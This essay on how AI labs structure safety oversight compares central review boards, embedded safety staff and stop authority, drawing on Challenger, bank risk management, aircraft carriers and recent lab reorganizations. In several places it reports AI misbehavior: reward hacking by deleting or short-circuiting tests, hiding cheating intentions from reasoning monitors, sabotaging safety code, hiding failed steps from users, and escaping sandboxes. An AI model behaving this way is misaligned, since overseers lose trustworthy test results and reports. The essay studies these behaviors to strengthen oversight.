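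Google DeepMind also tries to keep its test results reliable. For its Gemini 2.5 models, people outside the development team ran a separate set of tests. They kept the questions secret from the developers and shared only general findings, which made it harder to train a model to pass. A central testing group can withhold test details much more easily than a specialist who works alongside the developers and shares their files.

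Anthropic relies more on two named people. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, together decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what happens to development and deployment. They then tell the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and help choose its directors. The board and the trust must also approve the report when a decision to go ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the dangers that other companies' models already create. That seems a sensible place for an extra check, because a company under competitive pressure can almost always find a rival that is behaving worse.

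Outside reviewers have a limited place in this system. Anthropic must use at least one if a Risk Report covers models that can largely automate AI research and the public version leaves out information that matters. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the company asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to request an outside review and has had to approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's list of changes. Some models will go into internal use between Risk Reports, though, and the next report will consider whether that decision was reasonable only after it has been made. Whether a review before use could keep up with frequent releases is a separate question.

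### Banks that pooled what they knew

The best evidence for a company-wide view of risk comes from the start of the 2008 financial crisis. The Senior Supervisors Group, made up of financial regulators from five countries, compared eleven of the world's largest banks and securities firms. Its *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008) examines why some lost much more than others when American mortgage securities collapsed in 2007.

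Firms that did better had shared information across the whole company. Some spotted the main dangers as early as mid-2006, which gave them up to a year to sell or hedge their positions while that was still fairly cheap. At firms that did worse, business units often decided on their own whether to take on more risk, and senior managers didn't realize how large the company's total exposure was. A bank might hold mortgage securities in one department, lend to a fund that held more of them in another, and promise emergency cash to a third party that owned similar securities. Each position could look reasonable to the people responsible for it, and only someone who added them up would see that one fall in house prices could hit all three.

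The regulators found a similar difference in how firms valued what they owned. The better firms built up their own expertise and checked the quality of the underlying loans, while others relied on credit ratings. The better firms also tried to use the same value for the same asset throughout the company. One way to test a valuation was to sell a small part of the holding and see the price. This is close to the argument for using one standard throughout a lab, but it adds that the standard has to be checked against outside evidence now and then.

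Some details of the report weaken the case for central control. The regulators criticized units that kept information to themselves, but also long management chains that delayed or distorted bad news. The firms that coped best had executives who discussed risks directly with the people running each business. These firms also updated the assumptions in their risk models quickly when conditions changed. So the lesson for a lab is to get information to one place quickly, and a board at the top of a long chain of approvals may do that poorly.

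The comparison is also weaker than it looks. The regulators judged eleven firms after seeing who had lost money, so a firm that avoided mortgage securities by luck could easily have seemed well organized. They published in March 2008, partway through the crisis and six months before the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. Their follow-up, *Risk Management Lessons from the Global Banking Crisis of 2008* (2009), found that many firms had given traders more status and influence than the independent risk managers who were meant to restrain them. Pooling information in a central group evidently doesn't help much unless others have to listen to that group.

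Banks also have an advantage over labs because they can measure most of their exposures in money. A bank's risk committee can add $3 billion of mortgage securities in one unit to $2 billion in another, but a lab's board can't add a 2% rise in successful attempts to trick a model to a new ability to find software flaws. The board can still notice that two teams depend on the same safeguard, and this kind of finding is probably what carries over best from banks to labs.

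### How doubts about Challenger's seals got lost

NASA's reviewers had years to consider the fault that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. On January 28, 1986, two rubber O-rings failed to seal a joint in the shuttle's right booster rocket. Hot gas burned through the joint, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard. President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers, a former secretary of state, which published its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) that June.

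Before each flight, NASA held a flight readiness review in four tiers, which it numbered from the top down:

- At Level IV, contractors certified that their hardware was ready. Morton Thiokol, a company in Utah, did this for the boosters.
- At Level III, managers at NASA's own centers examined the contractors' work. The Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama was responsible for the boosters.
- At Level II, the shuttle program manager at the Johnson Space Center in Houston brought the parts of the shuttle together.
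- At Level I, the head of space flight at NASA headquarters led the final review and decided whether to launch.

After the Level I review, a mission management team handled anything new until liftoff. On paper, this was a very good system. Every part of the shuttle had someone who knew it well and had to defend it to increasingly senior people, and the final decision belonged to someone who could see everything.

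Thiokol's engineers first found O-ring damage after the second shuttle flight, in November 1981. A year later NASA put the joint in its most serious category, meaning that a failure could destroy the shuttle and that the second ring might not work as a backup. Some NASA and Thiokol paperwork still described the joint as having a backup. After a flight in April 1985, engineers found that gas had burned through the first ring of a related joint and damaged the second. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until someone resolved or waived the problem. He then waived it for each of the next six flights and for Challenger. The commission found that the managers at Levels I and II hadn't known about the constraint, the reason for it or the waivers.

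The forecast on the evening before the launch was for unusually cold weather. Thiokol's engineers expected the O-rings to be at about 29°F (−2°C), and they feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal the joint. In a conference call with Marshall, they recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest flight so far. That flight had the worst leak past the first ring in this type of joint. But gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. Marshall's managers attacked Thiokol's reasoning, and Mulloy asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April to launch.

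Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued again for delay. A senior executive then told the vice president of engineering to take off his "engineering hat" and put on his "management hat". Four managers decided without the engineers, and Thiokol rejoined the call to recommend launching. Mulloy asked for the recommendation in writing. He and his boss mentioned the discussion to the head of their own center but told neither the Level II manager nor the Level I official who would make the decision.

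The engineers had also failed to show their best evidence. They had concentrated on flights with damage, where the connection with temperature looked weak. The connection became much clearer when the commission added the undamaged flights. At 66°F or above, 3 of 20 flights had O-ring damage, while at 63°F or below all four did. Anyone in the review system could have made this comparison, but nobody brought it to the call. An AI lab could easily repeat the mistake if its board receives a list of worrying incidents without the much longer list of runs in which nothing happened.

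Estimates of danger also changed on the way up to management. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, found that people at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures, and management gave the lowest. At management's figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose one.

### The safety office nobody called

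The Rogers Commission titled its chapter on NASA's safety organization "The Silent Safety Program". No safety representative was on the call the night before the Challenger launch, and none of the participants seems to have thought one should be.

The commission found two reasons for this weakness, both of which would matter at any lab. First, Marshall's safety and quality office reported to the part of the center whose work it was supposed to check. Second, NASA had cut safety staff as the shuttle program moved from development to regular flights. Of the 20 people in the chief engineer's office at headquarters, one spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth on its flight safety.

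The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident, recommended a new safety office whose head would report directly to NASA's administrator. It also criticized how the safety staff tracked problems, because incomplete records gave them little chance of spotting a trend in O-ring damage. Even a fully independent board would have had much the same trouble if it had only two part-time analysts.

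### How damage became normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who spent years going through NASA's records, argues in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the managers mostly followed the rules, which is a more worrying conclusion than the commission's. Over several years, engineers and managers came to accept O-ring damage as normal, through careful work that they presented openly at one review after another. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance.

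Each time, engineers found damage that the design didn't allow for, treated it as a possible danger and studied it. They then decided that it was within a safety margin and defended that conclusion at the readiness reviews. Once the reviewers had accepted it, the same amount of damage no longer counted as unexpected. For example, the original design allowed for no erosion of the rings, but after damage on a flight in early 1984, analysts calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test suggested that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches gone. On the April 1985 flight, one ring lost 0.171 inches. Engineers explained that this ring had probably never sealed properly and that a better leak test would prevent a repeat, and the shuttle kept flying.

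Reviewers at the higher levels unintentionally made this worse. They asked hard questions, and engineers prepared anxiously, but the answers came from the same small group that had accepted the damage. Presentations also got shorter at each level, so by the time an issue reached headquarters, the uncertainty behind it might have been reduced to one line on a chart. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, meaning that people at the top miss things because of how the organization divides work and condenses information, even if nobody hides anything.

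If the commission is right that the managers' judgment was the main problem, NASA could have fixed a lot by replacing them and improving communication. Vaughan's account implies that conscientious replacements would probably have made the same decisions. The commission's findings on the waivers and the conference call are hard to dismiss, and Vaughan may be too forgiving about the night before the launch. But her account better explains the preceding four years, which are more relevant to a standing board.

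A lab could normalize bad behavior in a similar way. Suppose a model tries to get around its restrictions in 1% of tests, and a board accepts this because monitoring catches every attempt. The next model does it in 2% of tests, which looks like a small increase from an approved level. After four more doublings the rate is 32%, though no one ever proposed anything much riskier than last time. The remedy is to compare each model with the original standard as well as with its predecessor. This is harder when the lab often rewrites the standard. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Not all of the changes loosened the policy, and the one that gave the trust power over outside reviews clearly tightened it, but a reviewer now has to work out which version to compare a model with.

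### Was the board to blame?

Defenders of central review can reasonably reply that NASA's mistake was to let middle managers filter the information. NASA's top officials never heard that Thiokol's engineers had opposed the launch, and the commission said they might well have decided differently if they had. On this view, a board that hears from engineers directly and has its own analysts wouldn't have the same problem.

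I would be unfair to the critics, however, to stop there.

In August 1985, staff from Marshall and Thiokol briefed NASA headquarters on the history of O-ring damage. They called the lack of a reliable second seal a critical concern but recommended that the shuttle keep flying. The commission concluded that the briefing was detailed enough to require a fix before the next flight. Filtering therefore explains the decision on the night before the Challenger launch better than it explains why flights continued during the previous five months.

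The reply is also a major concession. If a board is only as good as the information it receives, it needs people close to the work who will notice problems and aren't afraid to report them. The board can't easily tell when a worrying result has been left out of a file, because the file looks the same as one with no worrying results. Reviewers also influence what people tell them. Thiokol's managers later said they had felt they had to prove the launch was unsafe, when a readiness review would normally require them to prove it was safe.

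Labs can shift the burden of proof. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a capability threshold without direct evidence, because its testers couldn't rule it out. Under that rule, Thiokol's thin data on cold weather would have been a reason to wait. The rule is much easier to apply when it means adding a safeguard than when it means missing a launch date.

Labs can also give employees more ways to raise concerns with senior leaders. OpenAI's employees can ask for a summary of test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. Anthropic goes further and promises to show each unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees, any of whom might notice that something is missing. Its staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and a complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer must also go to a member of the board of directors. To help Boisjoly before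 the Challenger launch, a similar channel at NASA would have had to work at about eleven at night.

These routes work only if people trust them. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to its Safety Advisory Group and Safety and Security Committee. Their letter, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, warned that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak up. The letter gives only their side of the dispute. But if they are right about the effect, both bodies could learn less than before, even with all their formal powers intact.

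NASA strengthened its central safety office after the Challenger disaster but still lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. A board can demand better reports, hire its own analysts and protect people who complain, and a lab that wants central review should probably have its board do all three. The board will still depend on someone seeing a model's first strange behavior and knowing the model well enough to recognize it as strange.

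## The case for safety staff inside research and product teams

People who work with a model every day are the most likely to recognize strange behavior in it. Supporters of embedded safety staff argue that these staff see new risks first, can change a model while changes are still easy, and can fix many problems without calling a meeting. OpenAI cited similar reasons when it merged its safety and research teams in July 2026. Software companies have placed security specialists in their engineering teams for about twenty years, so labs have some experience to learn from.

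### Seeing a problem before it has a name

A summary of test results can leave out a lot of what a model does. Suppose the pass rate of Harrow's coding agent on its exercises rises from 70% to 78%. Dana, who reads a few dozen of the agent's transcripts each morning, finds that part of the gain comes from exercises in which it deleted the tests it couldn't pass. She also knows that an engineer changed the grading program on Tuesday, so she has a good idea where to look. A review board that received only the pass rates would think the agent had simply improved.

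Korbak and colleagues, the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, wrote that people who work on safety "see risks before anyone else". They have an interest in saying so, and they were describing safety researchers in general, not just those inside research and product teams. They added that they relied on outside experts to work out what to do about the risks they found. OpenAI's experience with its long-running model is better evidence, because staff discovered the model's failures by using it, after the company's existing tests had missed them.

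A separate safety department can also become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) includes this argument in the case it sets out for OpenAI's later changes. The O-ring problem on Challenger fits the description well, since NASA's reviewers had years of paperwork about it.

### Repairing a training environment

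The best argument for embedding safety staff in these teams involves reinforcement learning, in which engineers build a training environment consisting of tasks, the tools the model may use and a program that grades the model. If the grading program has a flaw, the model can learn to exploit it instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a model in training at OpenAI that discovered it could make a program quit before all the tests had run, which the environment counted as a pass. The researchers also tried penalizing a model whenever its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. Under strong pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped writing down its intentions, which made it harder to catch. Fixing the environment avoids that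 problem because it removes the reward for cheating.

A flaw in the grading can also affect a model's behavior far beyond the exercise. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues (2025) told a model about ways to cheat, then trained it in real Anthropic coding environments they knew were vulnerable. As the model learned to cheat, it also started to misbehave in unrelated situations. In one test, it tried to sabotage code for safety research in 12% of trials. Ordinary safety training afterwards made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. The researchers had made cheating unusually easy to learn, so 12% isn't an estimate for a normal training run. But the experiment shows that a lab may not be able to train away the damage later.

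The same safety advice is much easier to follow before a training run than after it. Suppose Harrow's next run will use 400 coding exercises, and 12 of them have a grader that the agent can fool. A specialist who tries to cheat on the exercises beforehand might find and repair all 12 in a few days. If she finds them after a three-week run, Harrow has to choose between repeating the run, patching a model that has already learned to cheat, and releasing the model as it is.

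A central team could also do this work if it had access to the environments and knew when each run would start. But training teams rewrite their environments constantly, and someone from outside the team has to ask for access, learn the code and persuade its owner to accept a change, most of which an embedded specialist has already done.

### Acting without a meeting

Some safety decisions are small enough for one person to make. A safety engineer on a product team might notice that the coding agent can delete files outside the customer's project, ask the engineer beside her to narrow its permissions, and see the change made before lunch. A review board might not consider the problem for weeks. Galbraith expected self-contained tasks to have this advantage.

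It only applies to decisions the team already controls. Dana can't stop another team from using the same model, and narrowing the agent's permissions might annoy a customer, in which case the product manager will want a say. Quick local fixes may also go unrecorded, so the next team could make the same mistake.

Sharing a team also changes how people treat each other. When OpenAI moved its "superalignment" researchers into its wider research group in May 2024, several AI safety experts told The Information, a technology news site, that separating them may have been a mistake from the start. They thought it could create a feeling of us versus them, though this was their opinion and the article cites no study of it. An engineer with a half-formed worry is probably more willing to mention it to a teammate than to someone who might hold up the launch. That would matter a lot for new kinds of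 risk, which people often first notice as vague worries.

### OpenAI merges safety with research

On July 10, 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI was merging its safety and research teams under one leader. Wired had seen a staff memo from Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and other outlets relied on Wired's account. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that Heidecke's work had covered alignment, reward systems based on written rules, and tests for dangerous capabilities.

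Until March, Sam Altman, the chief executive, directly oversaw the safety and security teams. He gave that up to concentrate on raising money, supply chains and building data centers, The Information reported at the time. Under the July plan, the safety teams report to Mia Glaese, who reports to Chen, the chief research officer. Glaese was already a vice president of research and the head of alignment, and Chen expanded her job to cover both research and safety, according to Wong in *OpenAI safety head Heidecke to leave firm after reshuffle, says Wired*. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under Glaese.

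Chen gave speed as the reason. "We are training models at a much faster cadence," he wrote. He said this had made release cycles much shorter and created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before" (Gizmodo, *Yet Another Safety Leader at OpenAI Has Left*). He also told Wired that safety work should have an "earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches (Engadget, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave much the same reason for further changes in August, promising "deeper integration" of safety with model development (CTech, *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*).

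This argument is reasonable. If a lab trains models more often, a safety team that arrives at the end of each run will spend its time on models that are nearly finished. The experiments on reward hacking suggest it would do more good at the beginning. A single boss can also resolve conflicts between the training schedule and safety fixes without involving the chief executive, and Glaese's background in alignment presumably helps her understand both sides.

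But most of the benefits Chen described come from where people sit and when they join a project, while Wired reported a change mainly to the reporting line. OpenAI could have put safety specialists in every training team and left them reporting to an independent head of safety, as Dana does at Harrow. Faster releases don't explain why the specialists also needed new managers. The best explanation is probably coordination, since two chains of command take longer to agree, though that delay is a fault only if the disagreements aren't worth having.

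Critics object that safety now reports to research. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, from the newsletter aidatumpoint, argues that the merger moves safety further from the decisions that set the pace of releases, and that Chen's memo treats speed as a fact that safety must adapt to. The newsletter also points out that OpenAI safety researcher Micah Carroll had publicly noted worrying behavior in GPT-5.6 when it worked as a coding agent. It says OpenAI responded with a reorganization when it could have slowed its releases.

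The critics and Chen disagree about this change, but both could be partly right. Safety staff may have more influence over how OpenAI trains a model and less over whether it should train or release the model. OpenAI's *Leadership updates* in March 2025 made Chen responsible for pushing the frontier "in capability and safety" and for getting research into products faster. When these goals conflict, a safety lead has to persuade someone who is also responsible for the model's progress, which could weaken the safety staff's independence even if everyone means well.

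Gizmodo acknowledges in an otherwise skeptical article that there is no direct evidence OpenAI made the change to trim its safety procedures. It offers a more generous explanation, that the industry is immature and a test that makes sense now may later become an unnecessary bottleneck. Outsiders would learn more from knowing how often safety staff changed a training run before it began, and whether they did so more often after July.

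### What practitioners told interviewers

Researchers have interviewed people who do related work inside technology companies, usually called "responsible AI". Most of them dealt with unfair or harmful products, such as a system that works badly for one group of customers. The best-known studies predate the current pace of releases and are useful mainly for what they show about daily work.

For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang, Cramer and Chowdhury interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organizations. Many described companies that acted only after bad publicity or other outside pressure. Individuals often did responsible-AI work on top of their official jobs, and it counted little toward promotion. The interviewees wanted companies to make this work part of ordinary product development and to reward people for it. These findings support embedding safety staff in teams,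 but doing so achieves little if the team's targets leave out safety work.

Ali, Christin, Smart and Katila (2023) reported more discouraging findings in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, based on interviews with 25 people whose jobs involved bringing ethics into product development. Many of them were therefore already close to the products, yet they struggled to get attention in companies organized around launches. They found it hard to express ethical problems in the numbers that managers used to set goals. They also lost contacts and knowledge they needed when their companies reorganized, which happened often, and those who raised concerns felt they were taking a personal risk. A lab that keeps moving its safety staff closer to the work may therefore lose some of the benefit with each move.

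Cooperation between specialties also takes effort that an organization chart doesn't show. Deng, Yildirim, Chang and colleagues (2023) held interviews and design workshops with 23 practitioners from 17 companies about fairness in AI products. The practitioners spent much of their time translating between engineers, designers and others who understood fairness differently. They often attached fairness checks to something the company already required, such as a privacy assessment. This work was unofficial and largely unrewarded, though Lawrence and Lorsch's integrators did very similar work as a formal job.

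None of these studies compared embedded teams with central ones or measured whether products became safer. People who agree to an interview may also be unusually committed or unusually frustrated. The complaint about launches applies best to AI labs, because it came up in companies that released products much less often than labs now release models.

### Security specialists in software teams

There was a similar argument in software security. Companies used to test a program for security flaws shortly before release, when a serious design flaw could be very expensive to correct. Many have since placed security engineers in development teams or appointed "security champions", developers who look after security alongside their normal work.

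After a series of damaging attacks on Microsoft's software, Bill Gates told staff in January 2002 to put security ahead of new features. Steve Lipner's *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (2004) describes the process that followed. A central security group assigned each product team an adviser, who worked with the team from early planning onwards. Developers analyzed possible attacks while designing the software, and the central group did a final review before release. Lipner reports 24 serious security bulletins for Windows Server 2003, compared with 62 for Windows 2000 over the same length of time after release.

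That is a drop of about 60%, but it is weak evidence for the effect of embedding alone. Microsoft also trained thousands of developers, bought or built better tools for finding flaws, and halted ordinary work on Windows for weeks to look for them. Lipner worked at Microsoft and helped design the process. The advisers also belonged to the central group, which kept the final review, so Microsoft's success is better evidence for combining a central group with embedded staff than for embedded staff alone.

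*Can Security Become a Routine?* (Poller, Kocksch, Türpe and colleagues, 2017) followed a software group for about a year after consultants had tested its product, trained its developers and left. The developers took the findings seriously and fixed flaws, but security didn't become a lasting part of how they worked. New features still filled their schedule, and managers expected them to fit security in themselves. One group can't prove much, but the result suggests that a good report and a workshop don't replace having an expert there.

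Industry surveys are weaker evidence than they appear. The Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM) records which security practices companies use, and companies with security champions tend to score higher. But having champions itself earns points, and richer companies can afford more practices of every kind. Overall, the evidence that embedding improves software security is suggestive but fairly weak, considering how common embedding is.

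Involving safety staff early is more valuable at an AI lab than involving security staff early is at a software company, because a software flaw can often be fixed after release with a small patch, while a behavior that a model learned in training may be hard to remove. But the lab's safety roles are also harder to staff. Security engineers have long public lists of known flaws, so a security champion with modest training can catch many of them. A safety specialist looking for a new kind of misbehavior has no such list and needs more expertise, which is scarce.

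### Crowded out or spread too thin

Embedded staff can fail even if they stay completely independent, most simply by running out of time. Suppose each launch at Harrow takes ten days of Dana's time for checking results, answering questions and helping with repairs. If the coding-agent team releases a model every 60 days, she has 50 days left to look for dangers nobody has thought of, but if it releases one every 12 days, she has two. Her manager may sincerely want her to do this exploratory work, but launch work can still displace it because only the launch has a deadline.

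Faster releases, Chen's reason for the merger, also create its main practical risk. They make it more useful to have safety staff in the team, but they also add product work that can take up those staff members' time. A lab can protect some of that time by automating routine checks or giving them to other engineers, or by rotating specialists out of launch work for a few weeks. It will be under pressure to cancel these arrangements whenever a launch runs late.

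Specialists can also become too scattered to learn from one another. Suppose Harrow places one in each of six product teams, and in the same month each sees two cases of an agent hiding a failed step from a user. To each specialist this looks like a glitch, and no one sees all twelve cases, which together would suggest a fault in the model that the six products share. The specialists also lose the colleagues who could tell them that their tests are poor, and a junior specialist may have nobody to learn from.

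TNW raised this objection to OpenAI's changes in August, arguing that no single team now had an overall view. OpenAI replied that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Jain, whom it called its head of safety. A shared manager helps if she has time to compare their findings. Having one helps less when a danger involves two subjects and each leader expects another to cover it.

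Meta went further in November 2023, when it broke up its Responsible AI team. Most members moved to the group building generative AI products, and others moved to the AI infrastructure group. Meta said it wanted to bring them closer to the development of its core products and technologies, which is the standard argument for embedding. Critics saw the move as dropping a safeguard during a race to release AI products.

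The case is harder to judge because the old team wasn't a strong central body. Business Insider had reported earlier that year that layoffs had left it a shell, that it had little autonomy, and that it had to negotiate at length with other groups before carrying out its plans. Its members may well have got more done once they joined those groups. There is little public evidence of how they spent their time afterwards, so Meta's decision illustrates the risk of scattering specialists but doesn't prove that it did harm.

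Meta also said the staff would keep supporting responsible AI work across the company. To do that, they would have needed time away from their new teams and someone to coordinate them, but Meta had just disbanded the team responsible for that coordination.

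## The case for combining local staff with central power to stop

Harrow could have both a review board and specialists like Dana. It could leave her in the coding-agent team, still reporting to the head of safety, and reserve a few decisions for a central group. That group would set capability thresholds, decide whether a model is novel enough to need a full review, and approve restarting anything that someone had stopped. The teams would make all other decisions themselves.

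This arrangement depends on treating stopping and restarting differently. A pause in training is rarely dangerous, so a lab can let many people order one. Restarting is riskier, and whoever approves it needs to know what the fault might have affected in other teams. Separating these decisions also avoids much of Perrow's dilemma, because people close to the work and people at the center no longer need control at the same time.

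MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing RAI Requires a Central Team* reports that half of 12 experts agreed with centralizing the management of responsible AI, but 11 of the 12 indicated in their comments that companies should manage it both centrally and locally. These are opinions about companies that use AI, and people who agree on "both" can still disagree about who makes the final decision. The article warns that a central team without clear decision rights will have responsibility "but none of the authority" to succeed.

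### Three lines of defence

Banks and other large companies often divide risk management into "three lines of defence". The people who run an activity are responsible for managing its risks day to day. Specialists in risk and compliance write the rules, advise those people and challenge their decisions. Internal auditors check both groups and report to the board of directors, which makes it harder for the chief executive to suppress their findings. The Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, set out the model in a 2013 position paper and revised it in 2020.

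Jonas Schuett, a researcher in AI governance, applied it to AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023). The table shows roughly who would fill each line, with Harrow as an example.

| | Job | At an AI lab | At Harrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First line** | Own the risk and manage it | Research and product teams | The coding-agent team |
| **Second line** | Set rules, advise and challenge | Risk, compliance and similar specialists | The central safety office |
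| **Third line** | Check the other two and report to the directors | Internal auditors | Nobody yet |

Schuett argues that the model would help companies find risks that nobody is covering and let directors oversee management more effectively. In a later article, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, he makes a longer case for the auditors, who could also be a contact point for whistleblowers. He admits that auditors slow things down and can come to share the interests of the senior managers they check. They also need enough expertise to recognize bad practices, and few auditors have ever examined a reinforcement learning run.

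Dana is hard to place in the table because repairing a faulty grading program is the training team's work, while judging whether the repaired exercises are safe to train on is the safety office's. If she does both, she is checking her own work. Harrow could avoid this by applying the model to tasks instead of people, so that Dana repairs the program on Monday and a colleague from the central office tries to fool the program on Tuesday.

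The model also leaves out stop authority, so a company can staff all three lines with capable people and give none of them the power to halt anything.

### How a junior sailor can stop a landing

The US Navy lets some of its most junior people stop flight operations on aircraft carriers. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes how those operations work. At busy times, aircraft land about a minute apart on a short, moving runway, close to fuel, weapons and other aircraft. Much of the deck crew is barely out of school, and the Navy moves people to new posts every few years, so there are always beginners on deck. Even so, serious accidents were much rarer than those conditions would suggest.

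An aircraft carrier's formal structure is highly mechanistic, with ranks, manuals and orders for everything. The crew worked that way in quiet periods. As the pace of operations rose, authority moved to whoever knew most about the problem, and senior officers followed juniors who had the right skill or a better view. *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (La Porte and Consolini, 1991) also describes a separate pattern for emergencies, in which people took up roles they had rehearsed. The formal ranks stayed the same in all three situations.

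A lab can't reorganize every time conditions change, and contingency theory leaves this problem open. A partial answer is for everyone to learn in advance when to defer to whom. This let an aircraft carrier crew switch between ways of working in minutes without changing its organization chart.

Any sailor on deck who saw danger could suspend flying without asking a superior, and had a duty to do so. If an aircraft was about to land, that meant waving the pilot off to try again. Officers might review the decision later, but they didn't penalize sailors for being wrong and often congratulated them publicly for being right. *The Arrogance of Optimism* (Martin Landau and Donald Chisholm, 1995) describes a seaman on the carrier Carl Vinson who lost a tool on the deck and reported it. The ship diverted its airborne planes to bases on land until the crew found the tool. The next day, the seaman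 received a commendation at a ceremony on deck.

Harrow could copy the rule in an afternoon, but convincing Dana that nobody will hold a mistaken stop against her would take much longer. On the Carl Vinson, the ceremony probably did more than the manual to convince the crew of this. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Safety in Context* (2025), Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School listed reasons people keep quiet about safety, including oppressive hierarchies and the fear of looking incompetent or negative. Giving people formal power to stop work doesn't remove any of these reasons.

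Carriers differ from labs in three important ways. A carrier's crew repeats nearly the same operation thousands of times, so sailors know what a clear deck looks like and can spot a wrench on it. The carrier is therefore a good example for a lab with frequent, familiar releases, but a much poorer one for a lab facing a new kind of risk. Stopping is also more disruptive at a lab, because pausing a training run may hold up hundreds of people, while waving off a pilot takes a few minutes and some fuel. Finally, sailors can see that the next accident might kill them, but an AI model may harm strangers months later.

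Rochlin and colleagues studied carriers because of their good record and didn't compare them with similar ships that had a bad one, so it is hard to know which habits kept people safe and which merely accompanied good training and plenty of money.

### Sagan on backups that cause accidents

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, looked for the same virtues in the organizations that control American nuclear weapons. They had never had an accidental nuclear explosion, so they seemed good candidates. For *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he searched their records and found many near misses, some of which the safety arrangements had helped cause.

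One involved the early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland. The Air Force worried that if it lost contact with Thule, it wouldn't know whether the Soviet Union had destroyed the station or a cable had failed. So it kept a B-52 bomber circling nearby to check. In January 1968, a fire broke out aboard one of these bombers, which crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs. The ordinary explosives in the bombs went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. Had the aircraft hit the station, commanders could have lost contact with both the radar and the bomber at once, as they would have expected in an attack.

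Sagan also found that the organizations learned badly from such events. People left embarrassing details out of their reports to protect their careers, and military secrecy kept outsiders from finding those details. This should worry AI labs. They have good reasons to restrict who knows about an unreleased model's abilities, but those restrictions can stop a specialist in one team from hearing about a near miss in another.

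In a 2004 article, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan explained how extra safeguards can backfire. One fault can disable all of them, people can relax because they expect someone else to catch mistakes, and managers can take more risks because they feel protected.

Suppose three reviewers each miss one in ten dangerous faults. If their errors are independent, all three miss the same fault one time in a thousand. Now suppose a flaw in a test they all rely on hides 5% of faults. The combined miss rate rises to about 5%, roughly fifty times as high. Or suppose there is no shared flaw, but each reviewer grows careless because two others will also look, and misses half the faults. All three then miss one fault in eight, so Harrow would have been better off with a single careful reviewer.

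La Porte replied to Sagan that he and his colleagues had never claimed to have a recipe for avoiding accidents, and had only described how some organizations did surprisingly well at dangerous work. That correction is fair, and the two sides are closer than the dispute suggests. Sagan's near misses show that adding a reviewer may achieve very little if the new reviewer depends on the same evidence as the old ones, but not that letting juniors stop dangerous work is a mistake.

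### OpenAI's procedure for a training run

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face incident and a pause in training, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases that combine local work with central vetoes. A safety case usually supports a decision to deploy a system, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. OpenAI wants one before a training run starts or continues, which is harder because the run will change the system the case describes. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

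*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes the steps in detail. Suppose Harrow follows them for the next version of its coding agent.

The training team first writes the case, which has to cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. For alignment training, the team explains how it checked the 400 exercises for graders the agent could fool, and how it will notice if the agent realizes it is being tested and changes its behavior. For containment, the team describes the sandbox, the sealed-off computing environment where the agent runs, and the attempts to break out of it. The team must also keep tamper-proof records of what agents do, so that investigators can reconstruct events. For monitoring, the team shows that its monitors catch known kinds of misbehavior.

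Someone else then looks for flaws in the case and writes a dissenting report with a separate estimate of the risk. 卜's wording could mean a member of another team or another member of the same one. Harrow should choose someone from another team, since a teammate would share the training team's schedule and probably its assumptions. An outsider might ask, for instance, whether the sandbox uses the same package server as other teams, which would have been a very useful question at OpenAI before July.

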